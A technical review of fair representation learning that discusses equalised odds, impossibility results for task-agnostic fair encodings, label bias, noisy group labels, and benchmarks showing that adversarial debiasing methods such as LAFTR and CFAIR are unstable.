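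This preference depends on how courts use the score. Suppose a high-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the races is 12 months times the gap in false positive rates. Wadsworth and colleagues measured a gap of 0.17 for COMPAS, which would make the difference about two months. Unequal precision does not directly lengthen anyone's sentence in this way. If a high-risk label instead brings help, such as a place in a treatment programme, missing people who need it may be the more serious mistake.

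Calibration matters more when a person interprets the score. Pleiss and colleagues warn that a judge who knows that a score of 0.6 means different risks for Black and white defendants has a reason to take race into account. The case for demographic parity is strongest where equal representation is itself a goal or a legal requirement. Chouldechova gives employment and university admissions as examples and finds the criterion hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Matsui Smola and Smola likewise suggest equal selection rates for hiring and equal error rates for criminal justice.

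## Can one representation be fair for tasks its designer has not seen?

An encoding that is independent of A in some population satisfies demographic parity there for every task. Equalised odds also depends on the label, which differs between tasks, so an encoding that is fair for one task may be unfair for another. In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved that this difficulty limits every encoder, and that even demographic parity can fail when the population changes.

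### Three kinds of user

What counts as a fair representation depends on who will use it. Lechner and colleagues distinguish three users:

- A malicious user wants to discriminate, so the representation is fair only if every classifier on it is fair.
- An accuracy-driven user minimises error and ignores fairness, so it is enough that the most accurate classifiers on the representation are fair.
- A fairness-driven user looks for a fair classifier that is still useful, so it is enough that one exists with error at most ε and unfairness at most η.

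For equalised odds, they measure unfairness as the average of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates, which is half of Madras and colleagues' measure.

These standards can differ widely. If a record determines exactly whether an applicant would repay, the most accurate classifier makes no mistakes and so satisfies equalised odds. A malicious user could use the same record to refuse applicants who would repay but whose other details suggest they belong to a group the user wants to exclude.

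### A new population

Lechner and colleagues prove that any classifier that approves some people and refuses others violates demographic parity in some population. Such a classifier must approve someone in one group and refuse someone in the other. In a population made up half of people like the first and half of people like the second, the two groups' selection rates differ by 100 percentage points. An encoding can therefore guarantee demographic parity in every population only if it maps everyone to the same value.

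Milder changes also do harm. Suppose the lender keeps the encoder that ranked each applicant within their group and still approves everyone ranked 35 or higher, but the second group's base rate rises from 20% to 40%. Good risks and defaulters in that group each receive the same mix of ranks as before. The lender now approves 51% of the second group and 35% of the first. LAFTR's limit on equalised-odds gaps would still hold after this particular change.

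A change in who applies within a group can break demographic parity, which compares rates within groups. A new ratio between the groups leaves those rates unchanged, so Lechner and colleagues' example of the problem is misleading. In it, a bank branch has 80 applicants from one group and 37 from the other, whereas the designer's data had 10,000 and 20,000.

Equalised odds fails too if the population can change arbitrarily. Unless a classifier is constant, always right or always wrong, there is at least one label, say repayment, for which it approves some people with that label and refuses others. A population could then consist only of approved repayers from one group and refused repayers from the other, giving true positive rates of 100% and 0%. This example requires repayers in both groups. When one group has none, the proof sets its missing error rate to zero, so the violation results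 only from that convention.

Real populations rarely change this much. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) derives limits on how far both criteria can be violated when the change is bounded. It covers covariate shift, in which the mix of records changes but the chance of a positive label for a given record stays the same, and label shift, in which the mix of labels changes but the distribution of records within each label stays the same. The limits could be estimated on real data even where these assumptions held only approximately. For demographic parity, a simple limit follows from the definition of total variation distance. If each group's distribution of encodings moves by at most τ, each selection rate moves by at most τ, so no classifier's selection gap can grow by more than 2τ.

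### Two tasks, one population

Even in a fixed population, no useful encoding satisfies equalised odds for every possible task. If a classifier that uses the encoding approves some people and refuses others in each group, we can define a label that matches its decisions in the first group and contradicts them in the second. The classifier is then always right in the first group and always wrong in the second, which violates equalised odds.

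Such a contrived label has no practical use, so Lechner and colleagues' main theorem considers just two tasks. If the groups' base rates differ on at least one task, no representation can both allow perfect accuracy on the two tasks and ensure that every classifier that uses it satisfies equalised odds on both.

Suppose one vendor predicts who would repay a loan, and another predicts who would open a savings account. The numbers are invented.

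| | Group A = 0 | Group A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, would save | 30 | 12 |
| Would repay, would not save | 20 | 8 |
| Would default, would save | 10 | 16 |
| Would default, would not save | 40 | 64 |

Perfect accuracy on both tasks requires an encoding that distinguishes all four rows. A malicious lender could then approve exactly the savers, and a malicious savings bank could target exactly the people who would repay a loan. For every classifier to be fair, the ones used by this lender and this bank must be fair too.

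The lender's policy satisfies equalised odds because it approves 60% of good risks and 20% of defaulters in both groups. The savings bank's policy does not, because it reaches 75% of savers in the first group but 43% in the second, and 33% of non-savers in the first group but 11% in the second.

Lechner and colleagues' lemma implies that changing the numbers would not help unless it equalised the base rates. If saving is a fair predictor of repayment, the ratio of savers to non-savers among good risks is the same in both groups, and so is the ratio among defaulters. If repayment is a fair predictor of saving, the ratio of good risks to defaulters among savers is also the same in both groups. These three ratios determine the share of each row, so the two groups have the same shares and therefore equal base rates on both tasks.

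If saving and repayment must predict each other fairly, then one prediction must satisfy both equalised odds and the strict form of predictive parity, which are known to conflict. When base rates differ between groups, only a predictor that is always right or always wrong can satisfy both. Lechner and colleagues overlook the always-wrong case. If one vendor predicts repayment and the other predicts default, a single-digit encoding serves both perfectly, and every classifier that uses it satisfies equalised odds on both tasks.

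The theorem also implies that giving LAFTR's adversary both labels at once would not solve the problem. The encoding with four codes hides A completely among people who share both labels, so the codes would not help this adversary predict A, even though the savings bank's policy is unfair.

### Less than perfect accuracy

An encoding that records only whether someone would save is fair for both tasks, whatever the vendor does with it. It predicts saving perfectly, and a lender who approves savers makes the correct decision for 70% of the first group and 76% of the second. The theorem therefore does not rule out useful encodings that give up some accuracy on one task.

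The identity for the selection gap shows how much they must give up. Write q₀ and q₁ for the base rates on the second task, and t′ and f′ for the classifier's true and false positive rates on it. A classifier has the same selection gap whichever task we judge it by, so if it satisfies equalised odds on both,

(p₀ − p₁)(t − f) = (q₀ − q₁)(t′ − f′)

The base rates are 30 points apart for repayment and 12 points apart for saving. Since t′ − f′ is at most 1, t − f cannot exceed 0.12/0.30 = 0.40. The saving-only encoding reaches this limit. The lender's classifier from the first example reached 0.70, but it had to be fair on only one task. If the base rates for saving were equal, the right-hand side would be zero, and a classifier that was fair on both tasks could not distinguish good risks from defaulters at all.

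The theorem does not show that users who aim for accuracy will produce unfair classifiers. If an encoding allows perfect accuracy on both tasks, the most accurate classifiers satisfy equalised odds on both. If the encoding only partly predicts a label, the most accurate classifier may have unequal error rates. Experiments can test whether it does, as in LAFTR's transfer test, where the vendors were indifferent to fairness rather than malicious.

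Similarity between tasks may also help. *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations* (2019) trains one representation on several tasks and requires each of its components to satisfy demographic parity on every task. A survey, *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), says that methods using task similarity in this way provably generalise to unseen tasks, but warns that fine-tuning a fair model on a new task can make it unfair. Lechner and colleagues left limits based on task similarity to future work. In 2026, Matsui Smola and Smola still listed as open the question of which features best serve a family of tasks.

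### Can a regulator judge one feature at a time?

Some policies forbid the use of a single feature, as "ban the box" rules do when they stop employers from using criminal history. Lechner and colleagues show that when a user is driven by accuracy, the effect of such a feature depends on what else the user can see.

Suppose an encoding shows which loan applicants would repay, except for one code shared by 15 applicants who would default and 10 from the second group who would repay. The most accurate lender refuses everyone with that code, so it turns away half of the second group's 20 applicants who would repay but none of the first group's. Adding a record of rent payments distinguishes the 10 who would repay from the 15 who would default, and the gap in true positive rates falls from 50 percentage points to zero.

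Now suppose 30 defaulters share another code with 25 good risks from the first group, and rent payments cannot tell them apart. Without the rent data, the lender turns away half of the good risks in each group. With the data, it turns away only the 25 in the first group, and the gap rises from zero to 50 points. The rent data makes the lender more accurate in both cases. This example follows the general construction in Lechner and colleagues' appendix. The twelve-person example in their main text does not show the effect, because the added feature increases unfairness for both feature sets.

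For malicious and fairness-driven users, the direction of a new feature's effect is predictable. It can never make a malicious user less dangerous or prevent a fairness-driven user from finding a fair classifier, because either user can ignore it. The size of the effect still depends on which other features the user has. For example, two yes-or-no features may each reveal nothing about group membership on their own, but if they agree for everyone in one group and differ for everyone in the other, a malicious user who has both can identify everyone's group.

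Lechner and colleagues also prove that when base rates differ, no representation can guarantee predictive parity against malicious users, even for one task.

### Flexible and universal representations

Proposals for reusable representations mostly avoid these results by aiming at demographic parity in a fixed population. In *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019) designed an encoding for users to adapt to different sensitive attributes as well as different tasks. Their encoder outputs a general part, z, and one number, bⱼ, for each sensitive attribute. It is trained to let a decoder reconstruct the record, make each bⱼ predict its attribute, and keep the b's independent of z and of each other. To enforce this independence, an adversary tries to distinguish real encodings from ones that combine parts from different people.

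A user who must not discriminate by sex deletes the number for sex, and one who must protect older women deletes the numbers for both age and sex. The encoder needs no sensitive attributes at that stage. On artificial images in which shape and position were correlated, deleting the number for shape nearly eliminated the selection gap with little loss of accuracy. The competing methods reduced the gap by no more than about 0.05. Results on celebrity photographs were mixed.

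The design has difficulty with correlated attributes. If sex and occupation are correlated, the numbers representing them cannot be independent of each other if both are perfectly accurate, so deleting the number for sex may leave some information about sex in the number for occupation. Creager and colleagues ended by asking how to extend flexible fairness to other criteria and how to make it robust to changes in the population. Lechner and colleagues say their theorems show that neither can be done. This is true of guarantees that cover every classifier, but partial protection may still be possible.

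Kairouz and colleagues call their representations universal because demographic parity carries over to any task. On Adult, they also tested hiding sex and family relationship together, which gives 12 possible combinations. The adversary identified the right combination for about 41% of people, compared with 40% for always guessing the most common one. A classifier using the same encoding predicted income with 79% accuracy, but predicting a low income for everyone would be right for about 75%, so the encoding had also lost much of the information useful for predicting income.

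Their proof assumes that the vendor's population has the same distribution as the designer's. Luo and colleagues make the same assumption, although their certificate covers every later task. Lechner and colleagues accept that demographic parity is achievable under this assumption, but doubt that the assumption often holds, since applicants differ between universities, bank branches and years.

### Tasks that the encoding predicts well

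In *Fair Representation*, Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021) sought guarantees for error rates on unknown tasks, assuming that the population does not change. They use two numbers, α and β, to describe an encoding. α is the total variation distance between the two groups' encodings. β is 1 minus the distance between the encodings of people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0, so it is small when the encoding predicts the label well.

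If α and β are both zero, equalised odds holds for every classifier, for the same reason as in Tachet des Combes and colleagues' result on labels that never share an encoding. Both can be zero only when base rates are equal. When either is nonzero, Shen and colleagues find the largest possible gaps by solving a linear program. These gaps grow at most in proportion to the larger of α and β.

They trained an encoder on the Adult dataset to reconstruct records while hiding sex, without using the income label. They then trained a classifier to predict income, and the table compares its gaps with the calculated limits.

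| Gap between men and women | Measured | Calculated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.029 | 0.146 |
| True positive rate | 0.038 | 1.000 |
| False positive rate | 0.010 | 0.526 |

The measured gaps are small, but a limit of 1 on the gap in true positive rates guarantees nothing. The limits also depend on a trained adversary's estimate of α, so they may be too low if a stronger adversary exists. The limits were tighter on artificial images with independent attributes, where the limit on the gap in true positive rates ranged from 0.11 to 0.34 across tasks.

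Shen and colleagues argue that weak guarantees matter little for tasks the encoding predicts badly, because nobody is likely to use such predictions. Their own result on Adult counts against this. The fairness penalty lowered the income classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two labels) from 81% to 68%, but people might still use predictions of that quality. Courts used COMPAS scores, which were right only about two thirds of the time.

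Experiments also show that success on the training task can be a poor predictor of success on other tasks. In *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) trained five recent methods for demographic parity with one label each, then tested the encodings on four other tasks per dataset. All five did reasonably well on closely related tasks and worse on weakly related ones. On the Heritage Health data, classifiers trained on some of the encodings had larger selection gaps than classifiers trained on the raw records.

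This does not contradict the guarantee for demographic parity, which requires complete independence. A classifier trained on raw records had a selection gap of 0.36 for the Charlson index but 0.20 for the least related task. An encoding that limits every classifier's gap to 0.25 would reduce the gap on the first task, but could still allow a larger gap than the raw records did on the second.

Pouget and colleagues blame the usual practice of training and testing an encoding on the same label. In such a test, a designer could replace the encoding with a single digit, the classifier's prediction, and get the same score. When they trained one of the methods to reconstruct records instead of predicting a label, its results improved on weakly related tasks but got worse on closely related ones.

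## What if the recorded outcomes are biased or group labels are scarce?

Every training objective for equalised odds compares people who have the same recorded label Y. If loan records misstate who would repay, the adversary compares some people who would repay with others who wouldn't, and a classifier can satisfy equalised odds on the recorded labels without treating equally creditworthy applicants equally.

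### Equal measured rates, unequal true ones

Suppose 40 of the second group's 100 applicants would repay, but the lender's records list 20 of these 40 as defaulters, perhaps because the branch in their neighbourhood counted late payments as defaults. The recorded base rates are then 50% and 20%, as in the first example. The classifier was trained to predict the recorded outcomes, so it treats these 20 people like other recorded defaulters and approves 10% of them.

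| Second group | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as repaying, would repay | 16 | 4 |
| Recorded as defaulting, would repay | 2 | 18 |
| Recorded as defaulting, would default | 6 | 54 |

The measured true and false positive rates are 80% and 10%, the same as in the first group, whose records are correct. But the true positive rate among people who would really repay is 18/40, or 45%, compared with 80% in the first group.

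A label-aware adversary can penalise an encoder for correctly identifying who would repay. If the encoder gave code 1 to everyone who would really repay, 25% of the second group's recorded defaulters would have that code, but none of the first group's. LAFTR's equalised-odds score would then be 0.25, whereas an encoder that reproduced the biased record would score zero.

Held-out data do not reveal the problem if their labels contain the same errors. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) calls this the "Biased Ruler" effect. It measured a model's performance gaps using both systematically biased labels and better labels, and found that the biased labels misrepresented the true disparities.

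### Distorted, missing and altered outcomes

Past decisions can distort a label, as when COMPAS data record arrests instead of offences. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, describe a hospital that uses the cost of care as a substitute for medical need. If minority patients have less access to care, their care costs less than that of majority patients with the same need. The minority patients the hospital selects for treatment can then be sicker than the majority patients it selects, even if the selection satisfies equalised odds.

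Sometimes labels are correct but exist only for people whom an earlier decision maker selected, a problem called selective labels. A lender, for example, learns who repays only among those who received loans. Suppose the old lender accepted every applicant in the first group who would repay, but only 10 of the 20 in the second. A new classifier approves 80% of the first group's 'would repay' applicants and 8 of the second group's 10 who received loans, so the true positive rates look equal. But it approves only 2 of the 10 whom the old lender rejected, so its true positive rate for the second group is actually 50%. The lender cannot see this in its data, which has no repayment records for those 10. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, prove that under certain conditions a fairness-adjusted classifier continues to harm the same groups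 that the earlier policy harmed.

An intervention can also change the outcome that a tool is meant to predict. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a school that tutors only boys, because the sessions clash with girls' sports practice. Every tutored boy passes the exam. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will seem to produce more false positives for boys, because some of the boys it flagged were tutored and passed.

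Coston and colleagues therefore condition on Y⁰, the outcome a person would have without the intervention. Counterfactual equalised odds requires Ŷ to be independent of A given Y⁰. They prove that equalised odds on observed outcomes implies this only under a balance condition, which they think is unlikely to hold when past treatment or its effects differed between groups.

They tested the difference on 100,000 simulated people in two groups with the same untreated risk. Treatment reduced the risk by 90% and reached 71% of one group and 40% of the other. They then adjusted a model's scores to equalise the observed error rates. The table gives the generalised false negative rate, which here is one minus the average risk score of people with the bad outcome.

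| | Less-treated group | More-treated group |
|---|---|---|
| Observed outcomes, before adjustment | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Observed outcomes, after | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Untreated outcomes, before adjustment | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Untreated outcomes, after | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The adjustment removed a 2-point gap in the observed rates but created a 6-point gap in the rates that matter for deciding whom to help. It harmed the group that had already received less treatment.

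Y⁰ is observed only for untreated people, but a designer can still estimate the right target, for example by training the adversary on those people and weighting each by 1/(1 − π), where π is the probability that someone with their record received treatment. This works if the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and if everyone had some chance of going untreated. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) instead uses post-processing to target counterfactual equalised odds. Similar weights can correct for selective labels, but not for applicants whom the old lender would never have approved.

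### When a constraint on biased labels finds the right classifier

A fairness constraint can sometimes correct for biased labels. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that the most accurate classifier satisfying equal opportunity on biased data can also be the most accurate on the true labels.

In their model, the best classifier approves the same share of each group and errs at random on a share η of people. The two groups therefore have equal true base rates. A fraction r of the population belongs to the disadvantaged group, where each positive label becomes negative with probability ν, regardless of the rest of the person's record.

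Suppose the first group has 300 applicants and the second has 100. The best classifier approves half of each group and is wrong 20% of the time. The records wrongly list half of the second group's creditworthy applicants as defaulters.

| | Group A = 0 | Group A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best classifier approves, recorded as repaying | 120 | 20 |
| Best classifier approves, recorded as defaulting | 30 | 30 |
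| Best classifier refuses, recorded as repaying | 30 | 5 |
| Best classifier refuses, recorded as defaulting | 120 | 45 |
| Measured true positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Measured false positive rate | 20% | 40% |

Ordinary training would produce a classifier that refuses the whole second group, because this avoids 30 recorded mistakes and adds only 20. Under equal opportunity, the lender would also have to refuse everyone in the first group who is recorded as repaying. Refusing the 150 people in that group whom the best classifier approves would add 90 mistakes, far more than the net 10 avoided in the second group. Training under equal opportunity therefore recovers the best classifier.

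Equalised odds, however, rejects the best classifier because its measured false positive rates differ between the groups, at 20% and 40%. The same distinction applies to adversaries. If the flips are random, people with a recorded Y = 1 are a random sample of those who would really repay, so an adversary trained only on them has the right target. An adversary trained on people with a recorded Y = 0 learns from a mixture of defaulters and people who would repay but were mislabelled.

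The full theorem also lets examples go missing. If the training data keep a share β₊ of the disadvantaged group's positives and β₋ of its negatives, recovery requires

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first condition ensures that the best classifier beats one that refuses everyone, and the second ensures that it beats one that approves everyone. Both hold for any flip rate below 100% if the disadvantaged group makes up at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient.

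Sharma and Deshpande also derive conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best classifier. It works in the example above because flipping labels does not change any group's selection rate, so Blum and Stangl's dismissal of it in all their models was too broad. It can fail when positive examples are missing, because this changes the mix of people in the disadvantaged group.

The assumption of equal base rates is hard to drop. If the best classifier approved 50% of one group and 25% of the other, and erred on 20% of each, its true positive rates would be 80% and 57%, so equal opportunity would rule it out even with perfect labels. A designer also has to know that the true base rates are equal, and the biased records cannot show this. The assumption that labels are flipped at random matters too. In the neighbourhood example, equal measured true positive rates hid a gap of 35 points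 because the errors followed a pattern that the classifier could learn.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data. Akpinar and colleagues simulated missing positive examples and trained a model with an equalised-odds constraint, which in theory also recovers the best classifier in this case. The disadvantaged group made up 20% of the population and η was 40%. With 300 training examples, the constrained model agreed with the best classifier on 84% of test cases on average. Agreement rose to 94% with 3,000 examples and 98% with 30,000. The model was a logistic regression with seven parameters, so a neural network trained against an adversary would probably need more data. With 3,000 examples and at most 20% of the group's positives missing, the unconstrained model came closer to the best classifier than the constrained one did.

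### Label bias does more harm when the data reveal the group

The effect of biased labels depends on whether a classifier can tell the groups apart. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) flipped positive labels in the disadvantaged group's training data, used no fairness method, and tested on the original labels. The table gives the gap in true positive rates, averaged over ten runs, and the AUC for predicting group membership from the other features.

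| Dataset and attribute | AUC for group | No flips | 20% flipped | 80% flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Census employment, ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

On Adult, flipping a fifth of high-earning women's labels more than doubled the gap. On COMPAS and the employment data, no change was statistically significant. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most correlated with group membership, the flips had less effect on the gap. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, that a representation that encodes group membership is more likely to inherit bias from the labels.

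This supports hiding the group, but doing so may spread the harm across groups instead of removing it. On the employment data, the advantaged group's true positive rate fell as well, because the classifier could not easily apply the bias it had learned to one group alone. A label-conditioned adversary also still lets the encoding reveal A wherever the biased label does.

### Few or faulty group labels

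Training the adversary requires data with A recorded, and equalised odds divides each group in that data into smaller cells by label. Beutel and colleagues' adversary had an effect with only 500 examples, but a random sample of 500 people from Adult would include only about 18 high-earning women. With so few, the 95% margin of error for a gap in true positive rates is about 25 percentage points, and a flexible adversary could memorise all 18.

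Errors in A make small cells worse. Suppose each person's recorded sex is wrong with some fixed probability, whatever their encoding. Write Ã for recorded sex. Among people with the same label, the measured gap is then the true gap multiplied by

P(A = 1 | Ã = 1, Y = y) − P(A = 1 | Ã = 0, Y = y)

On Adult, a true gap of 10 points between men and women would shrink as follows.

| | 10% of sexes wrong | 30% wrong |
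|---|---|---|
| Low earners (39% women) | 7.9 points | 3.8 points |
| High earners (15% women) | 5.9 points | 2.2 points |

The same errors shrink the measured gap more among high earners because women are rarer there, so men misrecorded as women make up a larger share of the recorded women. As long as the multiplier is not zero, a measured gap of exactly zero still means the true gap is zero. Random errors therefore weaken the adversary's training signal without changing its target. A designer who knows the error rates can compensate by requiring a smaller measured gap, as *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) does.

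In practice, the weaker signal can be harmful. *FairSplit* (2026) tested a fair classification method on celebrity photographs, with the sensitive attribute missing or wrong for some training examples. Without the method, the gap in selection rates was 52.8 points.

| Share of training examples affected | Attribute missing | Attribute flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.8 | 28.3 |
| 30% | 28.0 | 53.1 |
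| 50% | 36.7 | 54.0 |

Wrong group labels did much more damage than missing ones, and flipping 30% of the labels removed the whole benefit. These results are for demographic parity and a different method, so they only suggest how a label-conditioned adversary would behave. Still, they are a reason to leave doubtful group labels blank.

A designer may instead infer missing values of A from other data. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes systems in which one network estimates the missing group labels and an adversary then tries to predict both the known and estimated labels. According to the survey, this does not work when too many labels are missing.

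Inferred labels also have non-random errors. For example, the lender might guess group membership from an applicant's neighbourhood, while its classifier also uses the language the applicant speaks at home.

| People who would repay | Approved, A = 0 | Approved, A = 1 | Approved, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood taken to mean A = 0 | 38 of 42 | 2 of 8 | 40 of 50 |
| Neighbourhood taken to mean A = 1 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 12 | 16 of 20 |
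| Total | 46 of 50 | 10 of 20 | 56 of 70 |

The true positive rate is 80% for both inferred groups but 92% and 50% for the real groups. An adversary that sees only decisions, labels and inferred groups cannot detect this difference. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves a similar result for demographic parity: a prediction can be independent of each person's most likely group and still depend on their actual group. Inferred groups can still help if their errors are unrelated to the predictions among people with the same actual group and label. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) cites earlier proofs that post-processing with such inferred groups reduces the true equalised-odds gap, and that an upper limit on the gap can be calculated from the inference error.

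The broadest experiment on noisy group labels is less reassuring than it seems. In *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023) trained 14 classifiers on four datasets, flipping recorded sex with probabilities from 10% to 90%, and measured fairness with the true sex. Adversarial debiasing was among the methods that tended to keep error rates equal at every noise level. But at 50% noise, recorded sex carries no information about true sex, so the adversary cannot have kept the rates equal. On two of the datasets, even classifiers with no fairness constraint were roughly fair without added noise. The study's fairness measure also averages the signed gaps in true and false positive rates, so a 10-point advantage for men in one rate and for women in the other would count as perfect fairness.

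One method in the comparison, adversarially reweighted learning, needs no group labels. Its adversary finds the kinds of people the classifier often gets wrong and gives them more weight in training. On three of the four datasets, it was about as fair as methods that used sex labels. However, the people it finds may not belong to the group a designer wants to protect, and checking this requires group labels.

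Ceccon and colleagues recommend saving scarce group data for testing. In their experiments, removing the disadvantaged group entirely from the training data barely changed the gap in true positive rates on most datasets. But none of their models had an adversary. Training an adversary requires group labels, so a designer who uses one has to divide the labels between training and testing.

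## How do these methods perform in independent comparisons?

Adversarial methods have generally looked less reliable in independent tests than in their designers' own. Even so, *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites a survey that ranks adversarial debiasing among the three most widely adopted ways of reducing bias, alongside reweighting the training data and Hardt and colleagues' post-processing.

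### Benchmarks of LAFTR, CFAIR and adversarial debiasing

Reddy, Sharma and colleagues trained about 3,000 models for *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics* (2021). They compared ordinary networks with four versions of LAFTR, two versions of CFAIR, and the flexible encoder of Creager and colleagues, averaging each result over three random seeds. They used two datasets: Adult, with age as the sensitive attribute, and CI-MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits on a red or blue background. The task in CI-MNIST is to recognise even digits, and the background colour is the sensitive attribute.

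The table shows two settings in which the attribute and the label were correlated in training. On Adult, people under 30 made up 6% of high earners and 36% of low earners. On CI-MNIST, 10% of even digits and 90% of odd digits had a blue background. The gap is the average of the differences between groups in true and false positive rates, in percentage points.

| | Adult, accuracy | Adult, gap | CI-MNIST, accuracy | CI-MNIST, gap |
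|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71% | 23 | 81% | 35 |
| LAFTR, label-blind | 66% | 17 | 92% | 15 |
| LAFTR, equalised odds | 65% | 18 | 92% | 15 |
| CFAIR-EO | 75% | 3 | same as CFAIR | same as CFAIR |
| CFAIR | 80% | 4 | 82% | 33 |

CFAIR did much better than LAFTR on Adult and much worse on CI-MNIST, so the benchmark doesn't support a general ranking. The two versions of LAFTR performed almost identically on both datasets, so there is no evidence here that giving LAFTR's adversary the label helps. Every method failed on a version of CI-MNIST with a stronger correlation, where 1% of even digits and 99% of odd digits had blue backgrounds. The gap there was 69 points for the equalised-odds version of LAFTR and 89 for CFAIR.

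Some features of the comparison favour CFAIR on Adult. The test sets contain equal numbers of each combination of label and group, so accuracy on them depends on the balanced error rate, which CFAIR minimises. Reddy and colleagues also kept each method's original network design, so LAFTR's encoding had 8 numbers and CFAIR's had 60. Even when age and income were uncorrelated in training, LAFTR reached only 71% accuracy, compared with 78% for the ordinary network, so part of its deficit probably comes from the smaller encoder.

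The figures are also optimistic because Reddy and colleagues report the best value in each column over all fairness weights, chosen on the test data. The accuracy and the gap in one row may come from different models. They tried five weights each for LAFTR and CFAIR. If five settings are equally good and their errors are independent, the best will look about 1.2 standard errors better than a typical one. In the Adult setting above, the test set had 227 people in each combination of label and group, so the gap in either rate has a standard error of roughly 4 points. Differences of a point or two in the table are well within that error, but the difference between LAFTR and CFAIR-EO on Adult is too large to dismiss.

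Reddy and colleagues also tried Zhang and colleagues' adversarial debiasing, using the original code, but dropped it because it remained very unstable after an extensive search for good settings.

Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) reported similar results from 45,079 training runs in *FFB*, the "Fair Fairness Benchmark". Their results for adversarial debiasing were scattered and showed no consistent trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Raising the adversary's weight did not reliably improve fairness. LAFTR had the steadiest fairness during training. The method with the best trade-off uses no adversary and instead penalises a kernel-based measure of the dependence between predictions and the sensitive attribute.

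This benchmark is better evidence of how easily the methods train than of how well they achieve equalised odds. Its adversaries received the prediction or the encoding without the label, and its trade-off plots show demographic parity. It also trained all methods on the same schedule of 150 steps, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found that the adversary's influence needs to grow over time.

The benchmark shows how much equalised-odds gaps vary without an adversary. Over ten data splits and seeds, an ordinary network on Adult had a gap between the sexes of 14.2 points with a standard deviation of 3.1, while its accuracy varied by only 0.3 points. On COMPAS, the gap between races was 29.0 ± 6.7 points. In a single run, a method could therefore appear to reduce the gap by several points when it has no effect.

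*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* reran adversarial debiasing on Adult and found an average equalised-odds gap of 14.2 points, the same as for the ordinary network in Han, Chi and colleagues' benchmark. The selection gap was 16.3 points, compared with 16.7 for the ordinary network, and accuracy was almost 4 points lower. The two set-ups differ, and the paper with the rerun proposes a rival method, which had a gap of 2.4 points. But if the figures are comparable, the adversary reduced accuracy and, on average, barely changed either gap.

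More recent comparisons are also unfavourable. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested LAFTR and about a dozen other methods on seven image datasets, including photographs of faces and of skin lesions. They first tuned an ordinary network carefully, then looked for models that narrowed the accuracy gap between groups without making either group worse off. Most fairness methods did not significantly beat the tuned network. Training on randomly altered copies of the images helped more often. This standard puts LAFTR at some disadvantage because it does not aim at equal accuracy, but the result still suggests that a badly tuned baseline can make a fairness method look effective.

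### Why is adversarial training unstable?

A model with two parameters is enough to show the problem. Let θ be the difference between the two groups' average encodings, and let φ be the weight that the adversary puts on that difference. Suppose the adversary's score is θφ. The adversary raises it and the encoder lowers it, with step size η:

φ ← φ + ηθ

θ ← θ − ηφ

The solution is θ = φ = 0, where the encoding reveals nothing and the adversary gives it no weight. But if both update at the same time, each step multiplies θ² + φ² by 1 + η², so the pair spirals away from the solution. With η = 0.1, its distance from the solution doubles about every 140 steps. If the two take turns instead, they circle the solution without approaching it. The encoder removes the difference, overshoots and creates one in the opposite direction, then the adversary reverses its weight and the cycle repeats.

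Real networks have other terms in their objectives, which can dampen or worsen the cycle. Smaller steps slow the cycle down, which fits the finding of Han, Chi and colleagues that fairness was more stable when they stopped training only after the step size had become very small.

The adversary's weight λ is also hard to set because a value large enough to change the results can make predictions much worse. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) applied adversarial debiasing to networks that predict whether students will answer questions correctly. It measured bias as the area between the two groups' ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area is zero if equalised odds holds at all thresholds. On one dataset, with gender as the sensitive attribute, values of λ below 0.3 made no difference larger than the variation between runs. At λ =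 1, the AUC of one network fell from 0.839 to 0.711, but the reduction in bias was not statistically significant (p = 0.20).

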